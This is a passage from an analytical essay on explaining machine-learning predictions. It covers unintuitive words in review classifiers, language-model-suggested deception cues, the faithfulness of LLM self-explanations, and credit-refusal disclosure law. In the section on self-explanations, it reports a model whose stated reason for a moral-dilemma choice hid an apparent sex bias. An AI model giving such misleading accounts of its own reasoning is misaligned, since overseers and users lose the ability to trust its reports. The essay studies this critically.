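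People can also write the reasons themselves. In *"Why is 'Chicago' Deceptive?"*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) used hand-written rules to explain the words that signal fake hotel reviews. Qu and colleagues note that this doesn't provide an algorithm for explaining other words. Someone would have to write new explanations for each new classifier, and the lists of strongest words for Qu and colleagues' five product review classifiers alone contain 2,000 entries.

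### Finding the words that need explaining

Most of those words need no explanation, since everyone knows why "great" is a good sign. To find the others, Qu and colleagues used BART, a language model that can estimate whether one text follows from another. They used it to calculate how likely a word was to be positive in reviews of a given kind of product, and treated that probability as an estimate of what people would expect. They counted a word as unintuitive if it was among the 200 strongest signs of a positive review but had a probability below 0.2, or among the 200 strongest signs of a negative review but had a probability above 0.8. They also included words with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, about which people probably have no clear expectation.

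They checked these estimates with 300 people recruited online, who each judged ten words as "positive", "negative" or "not sure". Five people judged each of the 600 words, and the word's score was

(number of "positive" answers + 0.5 × number of "not sure" answers) / 5

For example, three "positive" answers, one "not sure" and one "negative" give 0.7. The correlation between these scores and BART's probabilities was 0.91.

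This is a good result for a method that takes almost no computation, although the choice of words somewhat inflates it. The researchers deliberately picked words from the whole range of BART's probabilities, so many were easy cases on which people and BART were very unlikely to disagree. The correlation is weaker evidence that they agree on words in the middle of that range. The study also measured what people expect a word to convey, which is slightly different from whether seeing it highlighted would puzzle them. Still, a designer could use such a method to decide which highlights need further explanation.

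### Showing how customers use a word

Qu and colleagues built three tools to explain the unintuitive words, all based on the training data:

- A pie chart showed what share of the reviews containing the word were positive and what share were negative.
- A list showed 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word, chosen at random.
- A pattern display showed up to five typical phrases for each label, with three reviews for each phrase.

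The phrases came from a new algorithm. For a word and a label, such as "minutes" and "positive", it works as follows:

1. Take every training review that has the label and contains the word.
2. In each review, start with the word and add its neighbours, up to five on each side.
3. Ask BART how likely each of these phrases is to express the label. Keep the shortest phrase with a probability above 0.8, if there is one.
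4. From all the phrases kept, select the most frequent.
5. Add more phrases one by one, preferring those that are frequent but differ in meaning from the ones already selected.

For "money", this gives "worth the money" and "good value for money" on the positive side, and "waste of money" and "want my money back" on the negative side. The last step keeps versions of the same phrase from filling the display.

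The algorithm keeps only phrases that already sound positive or negative, which is also its main weakness. It will find a plausible phrase for almost any common word, regardless of why the word is actually predictive. If a website automatically added "minutes" to every five-star review, the algorithm would probably still return "installs in minutes" as the explanation, because some customers do write that.

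### What people learned from the tools

After judging their ten words, the same 300 people each considered four unintuitive words in the main experiment. The researchers divided them into six groups of 50. One group had no tools, three had one tool each, and two had the pie chart with either the reviews or the phrases.

Participants first used a slider to say whether the word suggested a positive or a negative review. They then listed scenarios in which customers might use the word to express that sentiment. Finally, they said whether an AI should treat the word as strong evidence. The correct answer was always yes, because the researchers had included only words that the classifier needed, but participants didn't know this.

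Without tools, participants got the sentiment right 50% of the time. In 25% of cases, they both got the sentiment right and said that the AI should use the word. Someone who tossed a coin for each question would do equally well. The table below shows which tools were a statistically significant improvement over having no tools.

| Tools | Right sentiment | Right sentiment, and the AI should use the word | More valid scenarios |
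|---|---|---|---|
| Pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phrases | Yes | No (p = 0.056) | Yes |
| Pie chart and reviews | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pie chart and phrases | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The pie chart helped people get the sentiment right, but they were no better at saying when a customer would use the word that way. They also didn't find the system significantly more understandable, helpful or trustworthy, while participants with either combination of tools rated it significantly higher on all three. No tool made people more confident in their answers. The list of reviews alone significantly increased the total time people took, but the combinations did not.

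Qu and colleagues conclude that a combination of tools is best. The results support this, particularly for the pie chart with phrases, which was the only display to improve all three measures in the table. But the researchers compared each group only with the group that had no tools, so a "yes" for one display and a "no" for another doesn't show that the two displays differ significantly.

### What counted as a correct answer

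A participant's judgement of the sentiment was "correct" if it agreed with the classifier's coefficient. Participants could usually get this right by picking the larger slice of the pie chart, because a word that occurs mostly in positive reviews will usually have a positive coefficient. In three of the listed scenarios, participants did this. One wrote that "zipper" is associated more with negative reviews. The researchers rightly did not count these observations as reasons.

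Participants also did better with phrases alone, even though that display contained no counts and showed phrases for both sentiments. They apparently used the phrases to judge which use of the word was more typical.

The question about whether the AI should use the word is a weaker test because the correct answer was always yes. Any display that makes people more willing to say yes will appear to improve their understanding. If the experiment had included a few shortcuts, such as "Posting", or words that were predictive only by chance, it would have shown whether the tools help people tell good features from bad ones. A developer needs to make that distinction before deleting a puzzling word. Qu and colleagues recognise part of this problem in their statement on possible harms, where they warn that numbers alone may lead people to accept a model's behaviour without understanding the reasons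 for it.

The scenarios come closest to measuring whether people knew the reason. A scenario was valid if it was relevant to product reviews, contained the word and fitted the sentiment that the participant had chosen. Someone who wrongly chose "negative" for "problems" and wrote "I had problems with the battery" would therefore have given a valid scenario. People with the phrase display could also copy a phrase from the screen. The measure therefore shows whether people could connect a word with a sentiment, but not whether they knew why the word was predictive. Classifying the scenarios also involved some judgement. The three researchers who tested the criteria reached an agreement of 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and one of them then classified most of the 3,447 scenarios alone.

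Most scenarios (3,030) were just examples of the word in use, but some participants wrote real explanations. In 347 scenarios, they described the word's meaning or typical usage, for instance that "heavy" means sturdy. In another 56, they considered why a customer would mention something at all. One wrote that "people don't tend to be happy if something just works". The researchers gave the same kind of reason for "fit", and it can't be found by looking up the word in a dictionary.

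### Asking a language model for the reason

Typical phrases work well for "minutes" but don't explain "Chicago", because the pattern lies in how fake reviews describe a whole stay. For the hotel reviews, Qu and colleagues therefore turned to language models. They gave four of them the 30 words that had been predictive in every training run and asked what language phenomena, meaning general patterns of wording, could be behind the words. They then merged and rephrased the answers into nine patterns. (The published table lists 29 of the words.)

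| Predictive words | Suggested pattern |
|---|---|
| **Genuine reviews** | |
| small, large, quiet, bathroom, floor, breakfast | Descriptions of the room that others could check |
| location, street, river, Michigan | Specific places and landmarks |
| rate, Priceline | Prices, booking sites or value for money |
| reviews, helpful, us | References to other reviews, or a wish to be useful |
| **Deceptive reviews** | |
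| luxury, luxurious | Too much emphasis on luxury |
| hotel, Chicago, Millennium | Generic terms and prominent place or brand names |
| seemed, recently, definitely | Certainty, or vague references to time |
| husband, vacation, staying, experience | Family roles or staged stories |
| food, towels | Attractive amenities without specific details |

Some of these patterns are much better explanations than others. The one about landmarks fits the words it is meant to explain and gives people something to look for. But "seemed" usually expresses doubt, so a pattern of certainty doesn't account for it. The suggestion that fake reviews tell "staged" stories about a husband is circular, since a reader can see that a reviewer mentions her husband but not that she made him up.

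Qu and colleagues treated each pattern in the answers as a guess until a test supported it, a method they call conjecture-then-validate. They asked the same four language models to classify the 1,600 Chicago reviews, first without any help and then with the patterns, but not the words themselves, in the prompt. They reasoned that real patterns should help the models spot fake reviews, while invented ones could mislead them. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall. In each cell, the first number is without the patterns and the second is with them.

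| Language model | Fake reviews caught (of 800) | Genuine reviews wrongly flagged (of 800) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 289 → 359 | 47 → 75 | 65.1% → 67.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 387 → 467 | 117 → 153 | 66.9% → 69.6% |
| Nova Pro | 155 → 225 | 73 → 71 | 55.1% → 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 290 → 339 | 68 → 83 | 63.9% → 66.0% |

All four models became more accurate, by between 2 and 4.5 percentage points.

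### Do the tests show that the reasons are real?

The F1 score rose for every model too, for example from 0.51 to 0.58 for GPT-5 mini. But F1 is a poor measure here because it rewards a model for flagging more reviews. A model that called every review fake would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score would be

2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

This is higher than any score the four models achieved, with or without the patterns. The unaided models had an accuracy between 55% and 67%, compared with 50% for guessing, and at least two thirds of the reviews they flagged were fake. Qu and colleagues also describe this unaided performance as no better than guessing, based on an average F1 score of 0.48, which is too harsh.

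The patterns made the models flag more reviews, and precision fell for three of the four models. A prompt full of signs of deception may simply have made them more likely to flag any review. Without the patterns, they had flagged far fewer than half of the reviews, so flagging slightly more might have improved their accuracy even if the patterns were worthless.

Another experiment makes this less likely. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest patterns from other sources and then tested it the same way.

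| Where the patterns came from | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No patterns | 66.9% | 0.59 |
| The model's own knowledge of deception | 59.9% | 0.57 |
| A sample of 30 genuine and 30 deceptive reviews | 62.7% | 0.56 |
| The predictive words | 69.6% | 0.66 |

Qu and colleagues compare the three kinds of pattern with each other, but comparing them with no patterns is at least as revealing. Patterns from the model's own knowledge also led it to flag more reviews (about 710, up from 504), and this made it less accurate, so making the model more suspicious was not enough to help it. This is the study's best evidence that the predictive words led to something real. It is also a reason to be wary of language models that explain things from general knowledge, since Haiku's own ideas about deception sounded reasonable but made its judgements worse.

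The comparison favours the predictive words in one respect, because they summarise what a classifier learned from all 1,600 labeled reviews, while the sample contained only 60. A larger sample might have led to better patterns.

The main test also has a flaw. The researchers tested the patterns on the same Chicago reviews in which they had found the 30 words. Each training run left out a tenth of the reviews, but the final list depended on all ten runs, so no review was completely new. The resulting bias may be small, because nine general sentences can't contain much detail about individual reviews. But a pattern that holds only in this collection would pass the test. "Priceline", for instance, might be a sign of a genuine review only because of where these guests booked their rooms. Setting some reviews aside before looking for predictive words would have avoided the problem.

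The test on hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles did use new reviews. On those, the patterns alone did not clearly beat single words, but adding them to the words made the classifier more accurate. To run this test, the researchers needed a number for how well each review matched each pattern. They used Gemma-7B, an openly available language model, asked it to write a hotel review with a given pattern, and calculated how likely it was to produce exactly the review in question:

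score = P(first word | pattern) × P(second word | pattern, first word) × …

This number depends on much more than the pattern. If each word has a probability of about 0.1, a review of 100 words scores about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and a review of 200 words about 10⁻²⁰⁰, whatever the pattern is. Unusual wording also lowers the score. If genuine and fake reviews differ in length or in how predictable their wording is, the nine scores could help a classifier even if all nine patterns were false. Qu and colleagues say that the scores don't have to be accurate as long as they improve the classifier. That is fine if the only goal is a better classifier, but it makes the improvement weaker evidence for the patterns. A placebo test would help here too, using nine irrelevant patterns, such as "mentions the weather", scored in the same way.

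Both tests also cover the nine patterns together, so a designer can't assume that any particular one is true. Only name-dropping has passed a separate test, which used the names of other cities. The other eight patterns need a similar test.

Hotel reviews by paid writers are also only one kind of deception. *A Cross-Linguistic Study on the Limits of Deception Detection* (Velutharambath, 2025) compares cues in several collections of deceptive text to see whether they are consistent across languages and data collection methods. The nine patterns would need a similar comparison before anyone taught them as general signs of lying.

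### The classifier's reasons and the writers' reasons

Even if a pattern is real, the classifier may not use it to make its prediction. The hotel review classifier, like the one for product reviews, adds up evidence from single words. It can't detect whether a description of a bathroom is specific enough to check, or whether "Chicago" is part of a hotel's name. The word counts towards "deceptive" even in "We took a boat tour of Chicago". It would therefore be wrong to explain a prediction by saying that the classifier detected name-dropping, although the people who wrote the fake reviews may have been dropping names.

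The classifier also predicts better from the words than the language models do from the patterns. Its average F1 score was 0.88 on Chicago reviews left out of its training, while the best language model scored 0.66 with the patterns. The flaw of F1 mentioned above doesn't explain this gap, since flagging every review would give a score far below 0.88. Either the nine patterns leave out much of the predictive information in the words, or the language models are bad at applying the patterns. In both cases, a reader who learns the patterns does not know everything the classifier uses.

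A display could present the fact about the model separately from the hypothesis about why the feature is predictive. One sentence could state that "Chicago" counted towards "deceptive", and another that writers of fake reviews may tend to repeat the hotel's full name, a hypothesis with some support. Combining the two in one sentence would make the hypothesis seem as certain as the fact.

### Do the suggested reasons help people?

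Qu and colleagues summarise an experiment from a 2025 paper in which 220 people had to spot fake hotel reviews without help from an AI. Those who had been given the patterns did significantly better than those who had seen only the predictive words. This is important evidence in favour of explaining why features matter, because in most of the experiments on highlighted features, people could become more accurate just by accepting more of the model's predictions. Here they had no predictions to accept, so they must have judged the reviews better themselves.

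It also shows that these explanations can be useful without the model. Many websites have no reliable filter for fake reviews, and it is easier to remember to be wary of name-dropping than to remember 30 words and their coefficients. But people can benefit from a pattern that is only roughly true, so their success doesn't confirm that each pattern is the real reason the words are predictive.

Qu and colleagues also interviewed eight people after they judged four genuine and four deceptive reviews under two conditions. In both conditions, participants saw the classifier's prediction with the predictive words highlighted, and in one they also saw each highlighted word's pattern.

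All eight participants were confused when they saw only the highlighted words, and one said, "I couldn't imagine why those words were highlighted". They guessed at the reasons anyway, but their guesses were often inconsistent with each other. When they saw the patterns, all eight began to talk about general ways of writing instead of individual words. Seven accepted some patterns and rejected others, depending on whether the patterns matched their own rules of thumb. One, for example, agreed that extreme superlatives were suspicious but disagreed with other patterns.

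The researchers call this calibrated trust, but that means relying on a model more when it is right than when it is wrong, which the interviews did not measure. People's rules of thumb may also be a poor way to judge patterns. Lai and Tan's participants did little better than chance without help, so their rules hardly worked. Someone who accepts only the patterns that agree with such rules may reject the ones she most needs to learn. The interviews are good evidence that people think critically about patterns and that single words leave them guessing, but not that their criticism is correct.

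### Putting scores into words

Many tools use language models for the simpler task of turning importance scores into readable text. *Tell Me a Story!* (Martens and colleagues, 2023) and *LLMs for XAI* (Zytek and colleagues, 2024) are both about such narratives. This research inspired Qu and colleagues, but they say it mainly paraphrases the predictive features.

For a hotel review, a narrative might read, "This review is probably fake, mainly because it mentions Chicago and describes the hotel as luxurious." This is easier to read than a bar chart and could prevent mistakes such as confusing the direction of an effect. But it contains the same information, so a reader puzzled by the highlighted word will still be puzzled. The word "because" may even wrongly suggest that the sentence explains why these features are predictive.

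A paraphrase is easier to check, however, because anyone with the scores can verify that it names the right features and gives their correct direction and order. If a language model adds that fake reviewers like to repeat the hotel's name, someone has to check that claim against the reviews instead. A tool meant only to paraphrase should therefore not add its own reasons, even if they make the text sound more natural.

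### When the model explains itself

When a large language model makes the prediction, users can also ask it for its reasons. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested how much such self-explanations reveal about the model, using 18 language models and cases from seven datasets, including heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. For example, a model read a short description of a patient and gave a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. Five other language models then predicted, with and without the explanation, how the first model would answer for another real patient who differed in at most two features.

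This is forward simulation with language models in place of people. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 78%, for instance, the normalized gain is 0.08 / 0.30, or about 27%. Normalizing makes it easier to compare models whose answers are hard to predict with models whose answers are easy to predict even without an explanation.

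The self-explanations of all 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (a normalized gain of 11% to 37%). This is evidence that the explanations contain information about how the models decide, though they produced less than half of the possible improvement.

Some explanations were misleading. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that one should avoid intervening when the number of deaths is equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

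Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models generally hide biases, although that example suggests one did. In the income task, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely when the two people differed in education, while differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. The researchers think the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant features.

Self-explanations also helped the predictors more than explanations from other language models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this to mean that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. A language model that explains why "Chicago" matters to a logistic regression is explaining a different model. It can read the coefficients, as anyone can, but it can't draw on self-knowledge. The favourable results for self-explanations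 are therefore no reason to trust its account of the hotel reviews.

An accurate report that a model gave weight to a patient's age helps others predict the model's next answer. It does not explain why older patients are more likely to have heart disease, or show whether something else accounts for the link in the data.

### Newer language models

The four language models in the hotel study date from 2025 or earlier, and more capable ones have appeared since. Mayne and colleagues tested some newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but only on explaining their own answers. Within two families of open models, larger ones tended to explain themselves more faithfully. The commercial models showed no clear trend, so a stronger model does not necessarily give more faithful explanations.

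A newer model might still do better on the hotel reviews, either by suggesting better patterns or by applying them more accurately. The original test can't tell which, because each language model had to classify the reviews with the patterns. A repeat of the experiment could give an old and a new model the same patterns to compare how well they judge reviews. It could then give both models' patterns to people. If people did better with the new model's patterns, that would show the new model is better at explaining the reviews.

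## When is it enough to know which features mattered?

For some purposes, but not all, it is enough to know which features mattered without knowing why they are predictive. For example, if a bank refuses a loan because of a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant can ask for a correction once she learns that the debt counted against her.

| What the person wants to do | What she needs to know | Is a list of important features enough? |
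|---|---|---|
| Contest a decision | Whether the facts behind it are right | Often, if the list is specific |
| Get a different outcome | What to change, and by how much | No |
| Find faults in a model | Whether it relies on something it shouldn't | Only for faults that people recognise by name |
| Act on a medical risk score | Whether acting on it helps patients | No |
| Learn about the world | Why the feature goes with the outcome | No, but it can suggest where to look |

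### What American lenders have to disclose

Credit is a good test case because American lenders had to give reasons for refusals long before they used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rules that implement it, entitle refused applicants to know the specific principal reasons. These must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". The lender doesn't have to give the direction of the effect either, so the notice may read "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If a scoring system counts the age of an applicant's car against her, the lender must disclose "age of automobile", even if she can't see how that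 relates to repaying a loan.

"Age of automobile" is a puzzling feature in a credit decision, just as "problems" is in product reviews. The law requires the lender to name the feature but not to explain to the applicant why it matters.

### Guidance on AI, issued and withdrawn

Lenders who use AI sometimes draw on data that applicants would not expect, which makes vague reasons a bigger problem. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) gives the example of an algorithm that rejects an applicant because of her profession. A notice that cited "insufficient projected income" would probably break the rules, even if the lender believed that profession matters because of future earnings. The lender would be disclosing its theory of why profession is predictive instead of telling her that her profession counted against her.

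The circular also says "purchasing history" is probably too vague a reason when a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops. It cites a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had limited credit lines because of purchases at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

People who want to contest a decision mostly need a specific reason. A customer who reads "purchases at pawn shops" can reply that she has never been in one, or that someone had stolen her card. If the notice gives only "purchasing history", she can't check anything. She needs to know why pawn shop customers default more often only if she accepts the facts but objects to the factor, for instance because she thinks it's unfair to judge her by other people who shop there.

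The CFPB withdrew this circular on May 12, 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. It also withdrew *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that day, which had affirmed that lenders must give reasons even when they use a complex algorithm. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau's statement that the withdrawal "is not necessarily final".

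Lenders still have to follow Regulation B after the withdrawal, because the circulars set out the bureau's reading of existing law and created no duties of their own. The bureau has since revised that regulation, effective July 21, 2026, according to NASCUS's *CFPB Rule Summaries*. But the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* does not list the duty to give reasons among the core changes.

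(A trade column by Liput (2026), *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a new "Circular 2026-03" of May 5, 2026. Its account closely resembles the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so the column may have confused the two, and lenders should not rely on it without checking.)

### Two correct notices for one refusal

Under the commentary, a lender can choose the principal reasons in several ways. It can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average.

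These averages play the same role as the baselines of importance scores. In a scoring system that simply adds up points from independent factors, an applicant's shortfall against all applicants is her SHAP value with the sign reversed. And as with other importance scores, the choice of baseline can change the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pass mark is 98:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
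|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 50 | 75 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 30 | 32 |
| Age of automobile | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Total | 55 | 100 | 122 |

Compared with people who just passed, she is 20 points short on residence, 15 on her car and 10 on payment history, so a lender that gives two reasons would name residence and the car. Compared with all applicants, she is 35 points short on payment history, 22 on residence and 10 on the car, so the lender would name payment history and residence. Both notices are accurate and follow methods the commentary approves, but only the second mentions her payment history.

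### What would get her accepted?

Neither notice answers this question. She needs 43 more points. If she got the notice about residence and the car, and raised her points for both to the average of applicants who barely passed, she would have 90 points and the lender would refuse her again.

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) objects that importance scores in general don't show which changes would reverse a decision. Suppose income and loan amount were the two most important features in a loan refusal. The applicant still can't tell whether changing one of them would be enough, whether she would have to change both, or whether she would be refused even then.

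They propose counterfactual explanations instead, and define them strictly. An explanation is a set of inputs such that changing all of them changes the decision, while changing only some of them does not. If "changing" a factor means moving it to the average of all applicants, the applicant in the example has two such explanations:

- Payment history and length of residence, which would bring her to 112 points.
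- Payment history and age of automobile, which would bring her to 100.

Both of her ways to pass include improving her payment history, so she can't pass without doing that, but it isn't enough alone (90 points). One of them also includes the car, which has the smallest shortfall against all applicants and would not appear on that notice.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues also point out that explaining a prediction differs from explaining a decision. A lender may lend to someone with a fairly high probability of default if the interest rate is high enough. Importance scores for the predicted probability leave out the interest rate and the cut-off, although either could have determined the decision.

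In their table, Liao and colleagues pair local importance scores with the question "why". For users who want a different result, they list a separate question, "how to be that", which they pair with counterfactual methods.

A counterfactual explanation isn't quite advice, though. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that it doesn't necessarily describe cause and effect outside the system. If the applicant borrowed money for a newer car, she would gain points but might become less able to repay the loan. She also can't do much about her length of residence except wait.

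### What European law adds

*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a case in Austria in which a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after she failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that the agency had infringed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". A court that had to enforce this decision then asked the EU Court of Justice what the agency must do in practice.

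The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22. A person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result, according to the paragraph quoted by the German data protection site datenschutz notizen. The CJEU's press release confirms that this also applies to credit checks like hers. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, adds that she must be able to understand which of her personal data went into the decision. The agency does not have to hand over the algorithm. If it claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, there can be closed proceedings, as Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains.

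The Court also suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. This is much more than the American commentary requires, and would help an applicant who wants a contract next time. But even a perfect account of the procedure describes only the system. It might show how many points a scoring system gives for a ten-year-old car, but not why owners of old cars miss payments.

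Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also gives people affected by certain high-risk AI systems the right to ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope, the European leasing federation, notes. A list of important features could plausibly cover the main elements, but it would not cover the system's role, because an applicant would also want to know whether an employee reviewed the score or simply followed it.

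It is not entirely clear when this right starts. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the rules for credit scoring and similar systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. But the Act's general starting date is still August 2, 2026, and the amendment postpones only some obligations, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes. Article 86 is outside the chapter with the requirements for high-risk systems, so one could argue that it already applies. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules for those systems. Applicants probably shouldn't count on Article 86 before December 2027.

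### Rules that people can read but can't make sense of

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), by the legal scholars Selbst and Barocas, distinguishes such nonintuitive models from inscrutable ones, which are too complex for anyone to follow. The scoring system in the example is not inscrutable, since anyone can add up three numbers, but "age of automobile" is still a nonintuitive factor.

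Selbst and Barocas argue that credit notices and most technical work on explanations deal with inscrutability. People usually decide whether a rule is justified by thinking of a reason it would work, so showing them the rule helps only if they can think of one. Intuition can also mislead them, because an odd factor may be harmless and a sensible-looking one may hide discrimination. Selbst and Barocas therefore ask developers to document how they built a model, including what they chose to predict, which data they used and what alternatives they considered.

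A lender's records could show that the model predicted later applicants' payments less accurately without the car as a factor, and that the lender had checked whether the car was a proxy for ethnicity. A regulator could examine these claims, which importance scores don't contain.

The 2026 revision of Regulation B makes design documents more important for discrimination claims. According to the National Law Review, the CFPB removed liability for rules that are neutral on paper but do more harm to a protected group. Using a neutral factor now counts as discrimination under the regulation only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. Design documents might show that intent, which a list of important features can't do.

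A list of important features also can't reliably show that a model treats groups unequally. The experiments on fault-finding suggest that people can spot a shortcut they recognise, such as a message header, but miss those they have no reason to suspect. A lender's model could refuse women more often without using sex as a feature, and every factor on the list might look reasonable. An auditor would have to compare refusal rates for men and women who would repay equally well, which is difficult because nobody observes whether refused applicants would have repaid.

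Documentation would also have helped with the pneumonia model that counted asthma as a sign of low risk. A statement that the data contained nothing about treatment would have warned a hospital against using the model to decide who could go home, even if nobody had noticed the asthma rule. This is an advantage over feature importance, which requires someone to find the feature that looks wrong.

However, developers can document only what they know. A lender who doesn't know why old cars predict missed payments can truthfully write that the factor improves accuracy, but the applicant will be as puzzled as before. A lender who wants to sound convincing could also invent a reason, as the data scientists in the interview studies did.

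### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London doubts that doctors need to know why a feature matters. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and that it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Medicine has also adopted harmful treatments because the theory behind them sounded right. He concludes that when knowledge of causes is so patchy, carefully testing whether something works is more important than explaining how it works.

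This is a good reply to anyone who would reject an accurate model just because it relies on an unexplained feature. But an aspirin trial tests what happens when people take aspirin, while a test of a risk score's accuracy shows only how well it predicts what will happen under existing care. The pneumonia model could pass that test and still lead doctors to send the wrong patients home. Comparable evidence would come from a trial that compared outcomes for patients whose doctors used the score with outcomes for patients whose doctors didn't. London's argument supports this kind of testing, since he wants systems tested for the specific task they will perform.

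Doctors also need information that a risk score doesn't contain. Suppose only one intensive care bed is free. One patient has a 30% risk of dying that intensive care would not reduce, and another has a 20% risk that it would cut to 10%. The second patient should get the bed, although the score ranks the first one higher. A chart of the features behind each score would not show who should get the bed either, because it shows what contributed to the predicted risk, not how much treatment would reduce that risk.

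A practical objection to London's view is that doctors may ignore a model they don't understand, however well it has performed. Fernández-Loría and colleagues cite a field study by Lebovitz and colleagues in a radiology department where AI slowed diagnosis. Its recommendations often conflicted with the judgement of the radiologists, who couldn't see how it worked and often relied on their own diagnoses. Fernández-Loría and colleagues take this as a sign that such systems need to be more transparent. That's a fair point, but the study doesn't show that importance scores would have resolved the conflicts. In the experiment with biased diagnostic models, explanations did not protect clinicians from bad advice.

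London's argument is weaker in the credit case. A lender could say that car age, like lithium, works though nobody knows why. But a patient takes lithium for her own benefit and can refuse it, whereas the applicant is harmed by a rule that mainly benefits the lender. Evidence that the rule predicts well therefore doesn't settle whether it is fair to use it against her. To argue about fairness, she would want to know, for example, whether old cars cause missed payments or are merely common among people with little money.

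### Learning about the world from a model

That question is about borrowers. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to answering such questions with machine learning is usually a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's complexity. She calls this gap link uncertainty.

One of her examples is a neural network that recognises skin cancer from photographs. Its inner workings are opaque, but it can still contribute to understanding because plenty of independent evidence links the appearance of moles to cancer. Another network was said to detect people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. The evidence for a link between facial features and orientation was weak, and making the network's calculations visible would not supply more. The network might have picked up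 differences in grooming or self-presentation instead.

The credit example supports her view. The scoring system is completely open, but it doesn't show why car age predicts missed payments. One hypothesis is that owners of old cars face repair bills they can't afford. If so, missed payments should often follow soon after a large repair, and people who hardly drive should miss fewer payments than others with equally old cars. Another is that people with little savings both keep their cars longer and miss more payments, in which case repairs would make little difference. A researcher could test these hypotheses with bank records, and would need only one fact from the model, that car age matters.

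But she would need that fact, so Sullivan's argument needs a qualification. Doctors could suggest a reason for the asthma pattern only because a readable rule had shown it to them.
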